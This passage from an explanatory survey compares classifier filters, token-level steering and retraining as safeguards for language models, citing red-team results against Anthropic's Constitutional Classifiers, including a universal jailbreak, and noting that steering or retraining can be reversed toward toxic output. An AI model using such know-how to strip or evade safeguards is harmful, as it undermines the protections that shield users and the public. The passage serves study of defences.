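Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers add filtering to a modern, safety-trained model. They target a narrow range of severe harms, mainly help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. One classifier checks the user's request. Another estimates after every token how likely the reply is to turn out harmful, and the system stops the reply if that likelihood gets too high. This second classifier resembles RAD's scorer, but its estimate is used only to decide whether generation continues.

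In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that 10,000 synthetic attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level.

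Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that needs less compute. A linear probe on the model's own activations screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a stronger classifier. That classifier reads the reply together with the request, because attackers had found ways to get replies that looked harmless on their own. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and added about 1% to compute. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

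The developer made these measurements itself, and they provide little evidence about insults or other common kinds of harm. But no steering method discussed so far has withstood a comparable effort by people to break it. For rare, severe harms on a hosted model, the evidence for this kind of filter is much stronger than the evidence for token-level steering.

### Who controls the safeguard

Unlike steering and filtering, retraining changes the model's weights, so people who download a retrained model get the safeguard by default and have to train the model further to remove it. This protection is limited for GPT-2 Large because the original weights are still public.

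All these methods can also work in the opposite direction. When Deng and Raffel used RAD to steer toward positive text, 96% of continuations of neutral prompts were positive. When they reversed the goal using the same sentiment scorer, only 6% were. Reversing the sign of the toxicity reward would steer GPT-2 Large toward toxic text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use controllable generation to produce hateful material.

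Saglam and Kalogerias also note that their embedding method can be reversed to steer a model toward harmful output, but they see little malicious value in this for models that only continue text. That is reasonable for GPT-2 Large, which already writes toxic text readily. The argument would be less reassuring for a model that can give competent dangerous advice.

Retraining is just as reversible. When Gehman and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further on toxic documents, the toxic rate on non-toxic prompts rose from 48% to 77%. Training on clean documents lowered it to 23%. Quark trains the model to write text for all five groups, so a user should get more toxic output just by supplying the token for the worst group.

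Control therefore depends mainly on who runs the model. A company that runs it on its own machines can enforce steering, retraining or filtering, and can update a scorer or filter immediately. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on a scorer or filter, and should retrain the model but assume that some users will undo the retraining.

### Combining the routes

Retraining reduces the computation the other safeguards need, because it makes acceptable responses more common. If retraining raises the share of harmless responses from 1% to 50%, for example, best-of-N needs seven samples instead of 459 for a 99% chance of finding a harmless one. Mudgal and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they steered a DPO-trained model.

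It makes sense to retrain for harms that are common and covered by a stable rule, then steer for preferences that differ between products or change often. A filter is better for harms that are never acceptable, because steering only makes them less likely.

A filter placed after steering needs a different scorer from the one used for steering. Suppose steering leaves 2% of responses harmful. A filter that catches 90% of these would reduce the share to 0.2%. A filter with the same scorer would catch far fewer, because that scorer would have given most of the remaining harmful responses good scores.

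The filter can also trigger steering. In Hu and colleagues' CARE, steering only after the filter flagged a problem worked better than steering all the time. This also saves compute, since most ordinary replies don't need steering.
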